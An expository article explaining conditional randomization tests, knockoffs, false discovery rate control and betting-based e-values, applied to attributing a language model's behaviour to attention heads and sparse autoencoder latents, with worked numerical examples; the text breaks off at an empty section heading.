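# Conditional Randomization Tests and Knockoffs for Attributing Behaviour to Model Features

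## Attributing behaviour to parts of a model, and counting the errors

Conditional randomization tests and knockoffs are statistical methods for finding which of a large set of variables carry information about an outcome, while limiting how many of the findings are false. Statisticians developed them with problems like genetics in mind, where a study may measure hundreds of thousands of genetic variants and only a few affect a disease. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the inside of neural networks, has a similar problem. A language model has thousands of internal parts, or millions if divided finely enough, and researchers want to know which of them produce a given behaviour. They mostly use ablation, which means replacing the value of one part while the model runs and measuring how much the output changes. They then report the parts whose replacement mattered, usually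 without estimating how many are on the list by chance.

Whether such attributions can come with a stated error rate has begun to matter outside research papers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work. The team worries that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking as they improve, and it sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

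### Heads, latents and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each one. These numbers, and all the intermediate numbers that the model computes from them on a given input, are its activations. The vector at each position passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

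$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Since layers only ever add to it, its value at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier parts of the network have contributed, which is why it makes sense to try to credit the parts separately.

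The attention term is a sum over several attention heads. For each position in the text, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result at the current position. This is how information moves between words. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each position separately, and its intermediate values are the network's neurons. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in all.

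Much of that research concerns a single task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small did this 79.7% of the time. Researchers often score the task by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

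Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained the behaviour with 26 attention heads, sorted into 7 classes. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice. S-inhibition heads then suppress the repeated name (S stands for subject), and name-mover heads copy the remaining one to the output. An account of this kind describes a circuit, which is a subgraph of the model's computation graph that is said to carry out a task. Its nodes are parts of the model, such as heads, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Their tests supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps in it.

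Heads and neurons are not the only possible nodes. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them awkward things to attribute behaviour to, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders to split activations into cleaner pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer code $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that code:

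$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, z.$$

Each coordinate of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The code may be many times longer than the vector: an expansion factor of 8 on a vector of 4,096 numbers gives 32,768 latents. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

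The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation in the code. Because the function $\sigma$ typically turns negative values into exact zeros, the code with the lowest loss for most vectors has nearly all latents at zero. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Other designs omit the second term and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. Researchers hope that each latent then represents one recognisable concept.

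Heads, neurons and latents are all components, meaning internal parts whose value a researcher can read and replace.

### What replaces the component

In the notation of *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), $A(x)$ is the value of component $A$ on input $x$, and $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on $x$ when a researcher replaces that value with $a$ and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The common forms of ablation differ only in the choice of $a$.

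| Ablation | Replacement value | For a name-mover head on the Mary-and-John prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a = 0$ | The head adds nothing |
| Mean | $a = \mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | The head adds its average output over the task's prompts |
| Marginal resampling | $a = A(X')$, with $X'$ an independently drawn input | The head adds its output from some other prompt in the dataset |
| Matched counterfactual | $a = A(\pi(x))$ | The head adds its output from the same sentence with other names |

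The map $\pi$ in the last row sends each input to a near-copy that lacks the information of interest, and researchers have to design it for each task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several candidates for indirect object identification. Changing all the names exposes every component that matters to the task. Changing only which name is repeated, so that it is Mary, exposes only components that track who the indirect object is and where the name appears. A counterfactual ablation therefore measures sensitivity to one difference between two prompts, and a component that does not respond to that difference will score zero whatever else it does.

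The score itself is usually an average change in output,

$$\Delta_A = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the ablated output and the intact one. The response here is the model's own output. Some studies use the dataset's label instead, and measure how much worse the model does at giving the correct answer.

The choice of $a$ affects which components look important. Li and Janson scored the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification by each method and compared the rankings. Zero ablation agreed only loosely with the matched counterfactual, with a rank correlation of 0.590. Mean ablation and marginal resampling did better, at 0.825 and 0.828. (Their own proposal, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does the least damage, and causal scrubbing, an older method, resamples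 many activations together to check a whole proposed circuit.)

Each method gives every component a score, and the practitioner has to decide how large a score counts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) made this step explicit in an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output through the computation graph. At each edge, it swaps in the activation from a corrupted prompt and checks how far the model's output distribution moves. If the extra movement is below a threshold $\tau$, chosen by the practitioner, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

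That is a good result, but it shows how the field has had to count false positives. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC over a range of thresholds and compared its output with circuits from earlier manual work. This way of counting needs a trusted circuit, which a new task doesn't have. It also counts a real edge as a false positive if the earlier researchers missed it. Barez and colleagues propose a broad framework for evaluating interpretability methods, but concede that its thresholds may also lack theoretical grounding.

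### P-values

Statisticians set thresholds differently, by first working out what scores would look like if there were nothing to find. Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect-object prompts and it gets 800 right. One latent of a sparse autoencoder is more active on average on those 800 than on the other 200. The response is again the model's own output, marked right or wrong. The null hypothesis, which the researcher tries to reject, is that the latent's activation is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

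If the null hypothesis holds, it is as if the marks were assigned to the prompts at random. So the researcher shuffles the marks among the prompts 999 times and recomputes the difference in average activation each time. If 12 of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1 + 12)/(1 + 999) = 0.013$, where the added 1s count the real arrangement. A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one the researcher observed.

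A test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is at most 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, or false positive. When the null hypothesis is true, a test at this level makes that error at most 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it detects an effect when there is one. Power rises with the size of the effect and the number of prompts, and falls as the level gets stricter.

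### Thirty-two thousand tests at once

A 5% risk is tolerable for one latent. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents invites 32,768 tests, and if none of the latents has anything to do with the task, the expected number of false positives at the 0.05 level is

$$32{,}768 \times 0.05 \approx 1{,}638.$$

A researcher who looked through those 1,638 latents would very likely find some with plausible-looking meanings.

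Most of the reported latents can be spurious even when some effects are real. Suppose 300 latents truly relate to the response and the test has 80% power, so that it finds 240 of them. Each test holds its false positive rate at 5%, but the other 32,468 latents still contribute about 1,623 false positives, so around 87% of the reported latents are spurious.

The oldest remedy controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here $0.05/32{,}768$, or about 0.0000015. A shuffling test would need at least 655,359 shuffles per latent to produce a p-value that small, and weak effects would rarely reach it with any number of shuffles. The correction is sensible when one false finding would be a disaster, but it is probably too strict for a first list of candidate latents.

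In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling something looser. If a procedure reports $R$ findings and $V$ of them are false, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false ones,

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right],$$

where the maximum only prevents division by zero when the list is empty. An FDR of 0.10 means that about a tenth of the reported latents are false on average over repetitions of the study. Any one list may do better or worse.

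The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR at or below a chosen $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and reports the first $k$. With ten tests and $q = 0.10$, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.10. If the sorted p-values begin 0.001, 0.008, 0.034, 0.036 and 0.21, and the rest are larger, the third is above its cut-off but the fourth is below its own, so the procedure reports all four. Bonferroni at the same level would report two. A p-value threshold of $t$ lets through at most about $mt$ false positives, so if $k$ findings pass, the false share is roughly $mt/k$. Setting this equal to $q$ gives the cut-off $t = kq/m$.

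The guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence, but the p-values for latents may satisfy neither condition. Barez and colleagues describe dictionaries in which several latents encode nearly the same concept and tend to activate together. A version of the procedure that is valid under any dependence divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 11 for 32,768 latents.

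### Conditional independence

The procedure inherits whatever null hypothesis the p-values came from, and "no relation at all" is a weak one to reject. Among primary-school children, those with bigger feet read better. A test of shoe size against reading score in a large school will reject the null hypothesis, and it will be right to, since older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age the relation disappears. Shoe size is then conditionally independent of reading score given age: it carries no further information about reading for someone who already has the child's age. In symbols, $X$ is conditionally independent of $Y$ given $Z$ when

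$$P(Y \mid X, Z) = P(Y \mid Z).$$

Latents can be related in the same way. Suppose GPT-2 small fails more often when the two mentions of John are far apart. One latent tracks that distance, and another tracks the length of the prompt. Longer prompts tend to have longer gaps, so with enough prompts both latents will pass the shuffling test and remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. But once we know the first latent's value, the second may give no further information about whether the model's answer is right.

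The null hypothesis of both the conditional randomization test and the knockoff filter is that a latent is independent of the response given the other latents. Shuffling the marks, like marginal resampling, gives each prompt the latent's value from some other prompt. The two newer methods instead compare the real latent with synthetic values that preserve its relations to the other latents but are generated without using the response. In the schoolchildren example, this would mean giving each child the shoe size of another child of the same age, whereas the shuffling test would use any child in the school.

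## How conditional randomization tests and knockoffs control false discoveries

To generate such synthetic values, a researcher has to know how each latent varies with the others. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) made that knowledge its central assumption. It introduced the conditional randomization test and extended the knockoff filter, which Barber and Candès had designed for linear regression in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014).

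### The model-X assumption

Let $X = (X_1, \dots, X_m)$ be the features, for instance the activations of $m$ latents on one prompt, and let $Y$ be the response. $X_{-j}$ stands for every feature except the $j$-th. The null hypothesis for feature $j$ is

$$H_j:\quad Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". A feature for which $H_j$ is true is a null feature. The observations (here, prompts) have to be independent draws from one distribution.

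Model-X methods assume that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features. They do not restrict how the response depends on the features, so the dependence can be nonlinear. There can also be more features than observations.

Standard regression instead assumes a particular form for the response given the features, and as little as possible about the features themselves. Its p-values can be badly wrong when there are many features. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression, the usual model for a yes-or-no response, with 500 observations and 200 features. The p-value of a null feature fell below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of the simulations, instead of the correct 5%.

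Any useful test of conditional independence needs some assumption about the distribution of the data. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves a "no free lunch" theorem: if a test has power against even one alternative at a given sample size, it rejects too often under some distribution for which the null hypothesis is true. This happens when the feature and the response both depend on the conditioning variables in a way too complicated to estimate from the data.

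The model-X assumption is most reasonable when researchers set the features themselves, as when they vary the inputs of a climate model, or when they have plenty of unlabelled data (observations of the features without the response). Geneticists, for example, may have many more genomes than patients with a recorded diagnosis. Activations are also plentiful, since a researcher can run a model on any amount of text and record them, even if marking the answers takes a lot of work. Even with many samples, though, researchers must still estimate the distribution, and a later section considers how well they can do this for activations.

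### The conditional randomization test

The conditional randomization test (CRT) examines one feature at a time. It starts from a matrix $\mathbf{X}$, with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature, and a vector $\mathbf{y}$ of responses.

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that tends to be large when feature $j$ matters, and compute it on the real data.
2. For each prompt, draw a new value of feature $j$ from its distribution given that prompt's other features, without looking at the response. Leave the other columns alone.
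3. Compute $T$ again on the altered data.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 $K$ times, which gives $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(K)}$, and report

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T^{(k)} \ge T\}}{K + 1}.$$

This has the same form as the p-value from shuffling, but it can give a very different result. The earlier example had two latents, one that tracks the distance between the two mentions of John and one that tracks the length of the prompt. Suppose the distance latent is active on half of the 1,000 prompts, and GPT-2 small answers 70% of those correctly and 90% of the rest, for a total of 800 correct answers. The length latent is active on 80% of the prompts where the distance latent is active and on 20% of the others, and is otherwise unrelated to whether the answer is correct. In expectation, it is then active on 130 of the 200 failures (65%) and 370 of the 800 successes (46%), a difference of about 19 percentage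 points.

Shuffling the marks produces differences centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a difference of 19 points looks highly significant. In the CRT, the researcher instead redraws the length latent, making it active with probability 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the distance latent. In the redrawn versions, the difference between failures and successes also averages about 19 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. The real difference is typical of these, so the test will usually not reject the null hypothesis.

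The proof that the CRT limits false positives is short. Let $X_j^*$ be a redrawn value. Then

$$X_j^* \mid (X_{-j}, Y) \;\overset{d}{=}\; X_j \mid X_{-j} \;\overset{d}{=}\; X_j \mid (X_{-j}, Y),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The first equality holds because the draw ignored the response. The second is the null hypothesis itself: once we know the other features, the response gives no information about feature $j$. So if the null hypothesis is true, the real column and the $K$ redrawn ones are $K+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, given everything else in the data. They are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The real $T$ is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$ values. For $p_j$ to be at most $\alpha$, the real $T$ has to rank in the top fraction $\alpha$, and the probability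 of that is at most $\alpha$. Ties can only make the p-value larger.

The argument holds for any statistic $T$ and any number of observations. A bad choice of $T$ reduces power but does not create extra false positives. For $T$, Candès and colleagues used the size of the feature's coefficient in a lasso regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, much as a similar penalty in a sparse autoencoder does to latents.

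A test that accounts for the other features can also detect relationships that a one-at-a-time comparison cannot. Candès and colleagues give the example of two independent fair coins and a response that equals 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. Each coin completely determines the response once the other is known, but neither is related to the response on its own, so shuffling would find nothing in any amount of data.

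### The number of resamples

Like the shuffling test, the CRT cannot produce a p-value below $1/(K+1)$, so testing many features takes many resamples. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which applies knockoffs to latents, uses 512 of them with a target false discovery rate of $q = 0.1$. If a researcher ran the CRT on that many and only one deserved to pass, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would require

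$$\frac{1}{K+1} \le \frac{0.1}{512}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K \ge 5{,}119.$$

Testing all 512 latents this way requires computing the statistic about 2.6 million times. If 50 latents passed together, the cut-off would be 50 times higher and $K = 102$ could be enough, but the researcher doesn't know in advance how many will pass.

The CRT takes prohibitively long when each computation involves fitting a model. Candès and colleagues compared it with knockoffs in a simulation with 400 observations and 600 features. The CRT had somewhat higher power but took about three years of serial computing time, even with shortcuts, while knockoffs took about six hours.

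Tests can save computation by no longer resampling a feature once its result is clear. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, but *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) uses p-values that do. It proves that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate with them under some conditions on dependence.

Li and Candès (2021), in *Deploying the Conditional Randomization Test in High Multiplicity Problems*, replaced the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with one that doesn't require very small p-values. The researcher first ranks the features by how promising they look, then records only whether each p-value is below a moderate cut-off $c$, such as 0.2. A null feature's p-value falls below the cut-off with probability about $c$, so the number of p-values above the cut-off, multiplied by $c/(1-c)$, estimates how many null features are below it. The procedure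 goes as far down the ranking as it can while this estimate, with a small correction, stays under a fraction $q$ of the number of features below the cut-off. The ranking must be independent of the p-values, and an uninformative ranking reduces power.

### Fitting the predictor once

Another option is to keep the number of resamples and make each one cheap. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, did this by choosing a statistic that never requires refitting. The researcher splits the data and uses one part to train a predictor of the response from the features. (This predictor is a separate statistical model, and the language model that produced the activations plays no part in it.) The researcher measures the predictor's average error on the held-out part, then replaces feature $j$ there with conditional draws and measures the error again, $K$ times. The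 p-value is

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \text{error with draw } k \le \text{error with the real values}\}}{K+1}.$$

This test is a CRT with a particular statistic, so the same guarantee holds. The p-value stays valid even if an adversary picks the predictor, though the test will find nothing if the predictor is useless. Evaluating a model usually takes far less compute than training it, and because the error is a sum over observations, the researcher can compute each observation's error on a grid of values once and reuse the results across draws.

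Because most of the data goes into training, the test loses power. Tansey and colleagues recovered much of that power with cross-validation, training several predictors so that every observation is held out from one of them, but they had no proof that the resulting p-values are valid.

Their benchmark also shows how much the conditional draws matter. They generated 100 data sets, each with 500 observations and 500 features. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, and only 40 features affected the response. When they used shuffled values instead of conditional draws, the false discovery rate was nearly 80%, against a target of 10%.

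Liu, Katsevich and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation*, avoided splitting the data. Their distilled CRT leaves out the feature under test when fitting the expensive model. In the simplest version, the researcher uses a lasso to predict the response from $X_{-j}$ alone and keeps the residual $r_y$, the part of the response that the prediction misses. The known conditional distribution supplies the expected value of feature $j$ given the others, and subtracting it leaves a residual $r_x$. The statistic measures how strongly the two residuals line up:

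$$T = \frac{|r_y^\top r_x|}{\lVert r_x \rVert^2}.$$

Redrawing feature $j$ changes $r_x$ but not $r_y$, so one lasso fit works for every draw. With 300 observations and 300 features, reusing the fit cut computing time by a factor of about 500. Power was sometimes slightly higher than the original's and sometimes slightly lower.

If feature $j$ has a normal distribution given the others, with standard deviation $\sigma$, it's possible to skip the resampling altogether. Under the null hypothesis, $r_y^\top r_x$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma \lVert r_y \rVert$. Using its absolute value as the statistic, the exact p-value is

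$$p_j = 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{|r_y^\top r_x|}{\sigma \lVert r_y \rVert}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This can be as small as the evidence warrants, so 512 features are no harder than one. For features with other distributions, Liu and colleagues transform the residuals to make them normal. That worked well for a skewed continuous distribution, but for a feature with only two possible values it cost up to 40 percentage points of power. Latents that are exactly zero on most prompts would probably have some of the same trouble.

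Distillation can also miss features that matter only in combination with others. If feature $j$ raises the response when another latent is active and lowers it otherwise, the effects may cancel in the residuals. A more elaborate version keeps a few of the most predictive other features and allows feature $j$ to interact with them. In one simulation with interactions, this raised power by up to about 25 percentage points.

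### Testing by betting

These tests require the number of observations to be fixed in advance. A researcher who checks the p-value after every batch of prompts and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will have a false positive rate above 5%, because each check is another opportunity for the p-value to be low by chance.

Testing by betting is a general approach to hypothesis testing that allows this kind of checking. The researcher starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true. Let $M_t$ be the money after $t$ bets. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy can make $M_t$ grow on average, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability that it ever gets large:

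$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

So the researcher can check the money after every bet and reject the null hypothesis once it reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a test at the 0.05 level. The money at any stopping point is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A larger e-value is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis, unlike a larger p-value.

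Shaer, Maman and Romano (2022), in *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting*, turned the CRT into such a game. For each new prompt, the researcher draws one synthetic value of feature $j$ from its conditional distribution. A predictor trained only on earlier prompts then predicts the response twice, once with the real value and once with the synthetic one. The score $B_t$ is $+1$ if the real value gives the smaller error, $-1$ if the synthetic value does, and 0 for a tie. The money becomes

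$$M_t = M_{t-1}(1 + vB_t),$$

where $v$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction at stake. The predictor then trains on the new prompt as well, and the game continues.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real and synthetic values are exchangeable given the response and the other features, so $B_t$ averages zero and the bet is fair. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) proves that, under the model-X assumption, this exchangeability is equivalent to the null hypothesis.

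The stake matters a great deal. Suppose the real value wins 60% of the time. With $v = 0.5$, a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it, and over many rounds the money shrinks, since

$$0.6 \ln 1.5 + 0.4 \ln 0.5 \approx -0.03.$$

With $v = 0.2$ the same sum is about $+0.02$, and the money typically reaches 20 after roughly 150 prompts. The researcher doesn't know the best stake beforehand, so Shaer and colleagues spread the initial money over all values of $v$. The accounts with good stakes eventually make up most of the total.

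In simulations, the ordinary CRT was more powerful than the betting test with few observations, and the two were about equal beyond 1,000. But the betting test can stop early in clear cases. Shaer and colleagues applied it to 1,555 samples of HIV, looking for mutations associated with drug resistance. For one mutation already known to have a major effect, 240 samples were enough.

E-values also help when tests are dependent. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, describe a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values, due to Wang and Ramdas, which finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(qk)$ and reports the top $k$. It controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, with no correction factor. A lone finding among 512 features at $q = 0.1$ would need an e-value of 5,120. Because the e-value grows exponentially with the number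 of prompts, reaching 5,120 in the 60% example would take roughly 420 prompts, compared with 150 to reach 20.

### Constructing knockoffs

The knockoff filter examines all the features together and doesn't use p-values. The researcher makes one synthetic copy $\tilde X_j$ of each feature $X_j$, fits a single model to the originals and copies, and checks which originals score higher than their copies. A null feature has no advantage over its copy, so the number of copies that score higher than their originals gives an estimate of how many null features score higher than their copies.

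For this to work, the copies need two properties:

1. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all $2m$ variables unchanged.
2. The knockoffs carry no information about the response beyond what the real features carry: $\tilde X \perp Y \mid X$. This is automatic if the researcher makes them without looking at the response.

With two features, for example, the first property requires $(X_1, X_2, \tilde X_1, \tilde X_2)$ to have the same distribution as $(X_1, \tilde X_2, \tilde X_1, X_2)$, where only the second pair is exchanged. So $\tilde X_2$ must have the same joint distribution with $X_1$ and $\tilde X_1$ as $X_2$ does. Drawing each copy separately from the distribution that the CRT uses isn't enough in general, because the copies would have the wrong joint distribution.

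Shuffling the rows of the whole feature matrix preserves the copies' relationships with each other but breaks their relationships with the original features. Barber and Candès tested this with 300 observations of 100 features, 30 of which affected the response, and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of features. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, shuffled copies gave a rate of 45.6%, and proper knockoffs gave 12.3%. The 70 null features were correlated with the 30 that mattered, so the lasso tended to select them. The shuffled copies lacked those correlations, which made them a poor comparison for the null features.

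When the features have a joint normal distribution, there is an explicit construction. Suppose that each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix. Choose a diagonal matrix $S = \mathrm{diag}(s_1, \dots, s_m)$ and give the originals and knockoffs together the covariance matrix

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - S \\ \Sigma - S & \Sigma \end{bmatrix}.$$

The knockoffs then have the same covariances among themselves as the originals do, and $\tilde X_j$ has the same covariance with $X_k$ as $X_j$ does. The only difference is between a feature and its own knockoff, whose correlation is $1 - s_j$. Swapping a pair rearranges the rows and columns of $G$ but gives back the same matrix, which proves the first property, since means and covariances determine a normal distribution. To generate the knockoffs for an observed row $X$, the researcher draws

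$$\tilde X \mid X \sim \mathcal{N}\big(X - X\Sigma^{-1}S,\; 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S\big).$$

The diagonal entries of $S$ should be as large as possible, because a knockoff that nearly duplicates its original will get about the same importance score even when the original matters. But $G$ must be a valid covariance matrix, which requires that $S$ and $2\Sigma - S$ have no negative eigenvalues. The simplest choice sets every $s_j$ to the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.

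For two latents with correlation $\rho$, that eigenvalue is $1 - |\rho|$. If $\rho = 0.3$, then $s_j = 1$ and each latent is uncorrelated with its knockoff. If $\rho = 0.8$, then $s_j = 0.4$ and the correlation with the knockoff is 0.6. If $\rho = 0.99$, the correlation with the knockoff is 0.98, which makes the two very hard to tell apart. With many features, the smallest eigenvalue tends to be tiny, so researchers usually choose a separate $s_j$ for each feature by minimising the average correlation between features and their knockoffs.

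For other distributions, Candès and colleagues give a general method that draws $\tilde X_1$ given $X_{-1}$, then $\tilde X_2$ given $X_{-2}$ and $\tilde X_1$, and so on, each time conditioning on all the knockoffs drawn so far. The method is exact, but these conditional distributions can be very hard to work out, so they often used approximate knockoffs that match only the means and covariances.

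### The W statistic and the threshold

Once the knockoffs exist, the researcher fits a model to all $2m$ columns and obtains an importance score for each one, such as the absolute value of its lasso coefficient. If $I_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\tilde I_j$ the score of its knockoff, then

$$W_j = I_j - \tilde I_j.$$

A large positive $W_j$ is evidence that the feature matters. Other scores and other ways of comparing them also work, as long as swapping a feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of $W_j$ and leaves the other $W$ values unchanged. This means the fitting procedure can't favour originals over knockoffs.

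For null features, the signs of the $W_j$ behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Swapping any set of null features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the features and knockoffs unchanged, by the first property. It also leaves their relation to the response unchanged, because the response doesn't depend on null features once we know the rest, or on knockoffs once we know the originals. So the swapped data, together with the responses, have the same distribution as the original data. The swap reverses the signs of the $W_j$ for the swapped features and changes nothing else about the $W$ values. Every pattern of signs among the null features must therefore be equally likely, whatever the sizes of the $W_j$.

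This makes it possible to estimate the number of false findings. If the researcher selects the features with $W_j \ge t$, about as many null features will have $W_j \ge t$ as have $W_j \le -t$. The total number of features with $W_j \le -t$ is at least as large as the latter, so it serves as a cautious estimate. Write $N^+(t)$ for the number of features with $W_j \ge t$ and $N^-(t)$ for the number with $W_j \le -t$. In the version of the method called knockoff+, the threshold $\tau_+$ is the smallest positive $t$ for which

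$$\frac{1 + N^-(t)}{N^+(t)} \le q.$$

The researcher selects every feature with $W_j \ge \tau_+$, or nothing if no $t$ satisfies the condition.

Without the added 1, the filter would make false selections too often when the list is short. If every feature is null, the largest $W$ in absolute value is positive half of the time. At that threshold there are no negative values, so the ratio is zero. The filter would therefore make false selections in at least half of such studies. The version without the added 1 does satisfy a weaker guarantee, in which $1/q$ is added to the number of selected features before computing the false share.

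Let $V^+$ be the number of null features with $W_j \ge \tau_+$ and $V^-$ the number with $W_j \le -\tau_+$. From the definition of the threshold, the false share of the list is at most

$$q \cdot \frac{V^+}{1 + V^-}.$$

Barber and Candès proved that the fraction has an expected value of at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most $q$. The proof resembles the betting argument. The signs behave like fair coin flips, so the fraction cannot grow on average as $t$ rises from zero, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop.

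### Fifteen features

Suppose a study has 15 features and gets these $W$ values, in order of absolute size. The last column is the ratio in the knockoff+ condition when $t$ equals the absolute size of the $W$ in that row.

| $W_j$ | Positive so far | Negative so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
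| 1.7 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| −1.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| −0.7 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 | 0.27 |
| −0.4 | 11 | 3 | 0.36 |
| −0.2 | 11 | 4 | 0.45 |

With $q = 0.2$, the smallest $t$ that satisfies the condition is 0.9, so knockoff+ selects ten features, even though the ratio was above 0.2 at some higher thresholds.

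With $q = 0.1$, knockoff+ selects nothing, because the ratio never gets that low with only six positive values before the first negative one. At this level, knockoff+ always selects either no features or at least ten. The numerator is at least 1, so selecting $k$ features requires $1/k \le 0.1$. To select exactly ten, the ten largest values must all be positive. *Asymptotically Optimal Knockoff Statistics via the Masked Likelihood Ratio* (2022) gives an equivalent form of the rule, which is finding the largest $k$ for which at least $(k+1)/(1+q)$ of the $k$ largest values are positive. With $k = 9$ and $q = 0.1$, more than nine of the nine values would have to be positive.

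Liu and colleagues saw this limit in real data when they looked for genes related to cancer stage among 164 genes in 1,396 breast cancer cases. They set a target false discovery rate of 0.1 and ran each method 300 times on the same data. The distilled CRT found exactly five genes in more than 80% of the runs. Knockoffs found none in about 45% of the runs and ten or more in the rest. Knockoffs are therefore a poor choice when a behaviour depends on only a few latents.

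The runs differed because each one drew new random knockoffs. Ren and Barber addressed this by showing that the knockoff filter is equivalent to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values, if each selected feature gets the e-value

$$e_j = \frac{m}{1 + \#\{k : W_k \le -\tau_+\}}$$

and the others get zero. (For individual null features these needn't average at most 1, but their expected sum is at most $m$, which is enough.) In the example with $q = 0.2$, the ten selected features each get $15/2 = 7.5$, exactly the value needed for ten findings out of 15. The researcher can repeat the knockoff draw many times, average the e-values, and apply the procedure to the averages. The false discovery rate stays under control, and the results vary much less from run to run. The minimum list length remains, however. No average can exceed $m$, and $k$ findings need e-values of at least $m/(qk)$, so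 $k$ is still at least $1/q$.

### How to read a list of selected features

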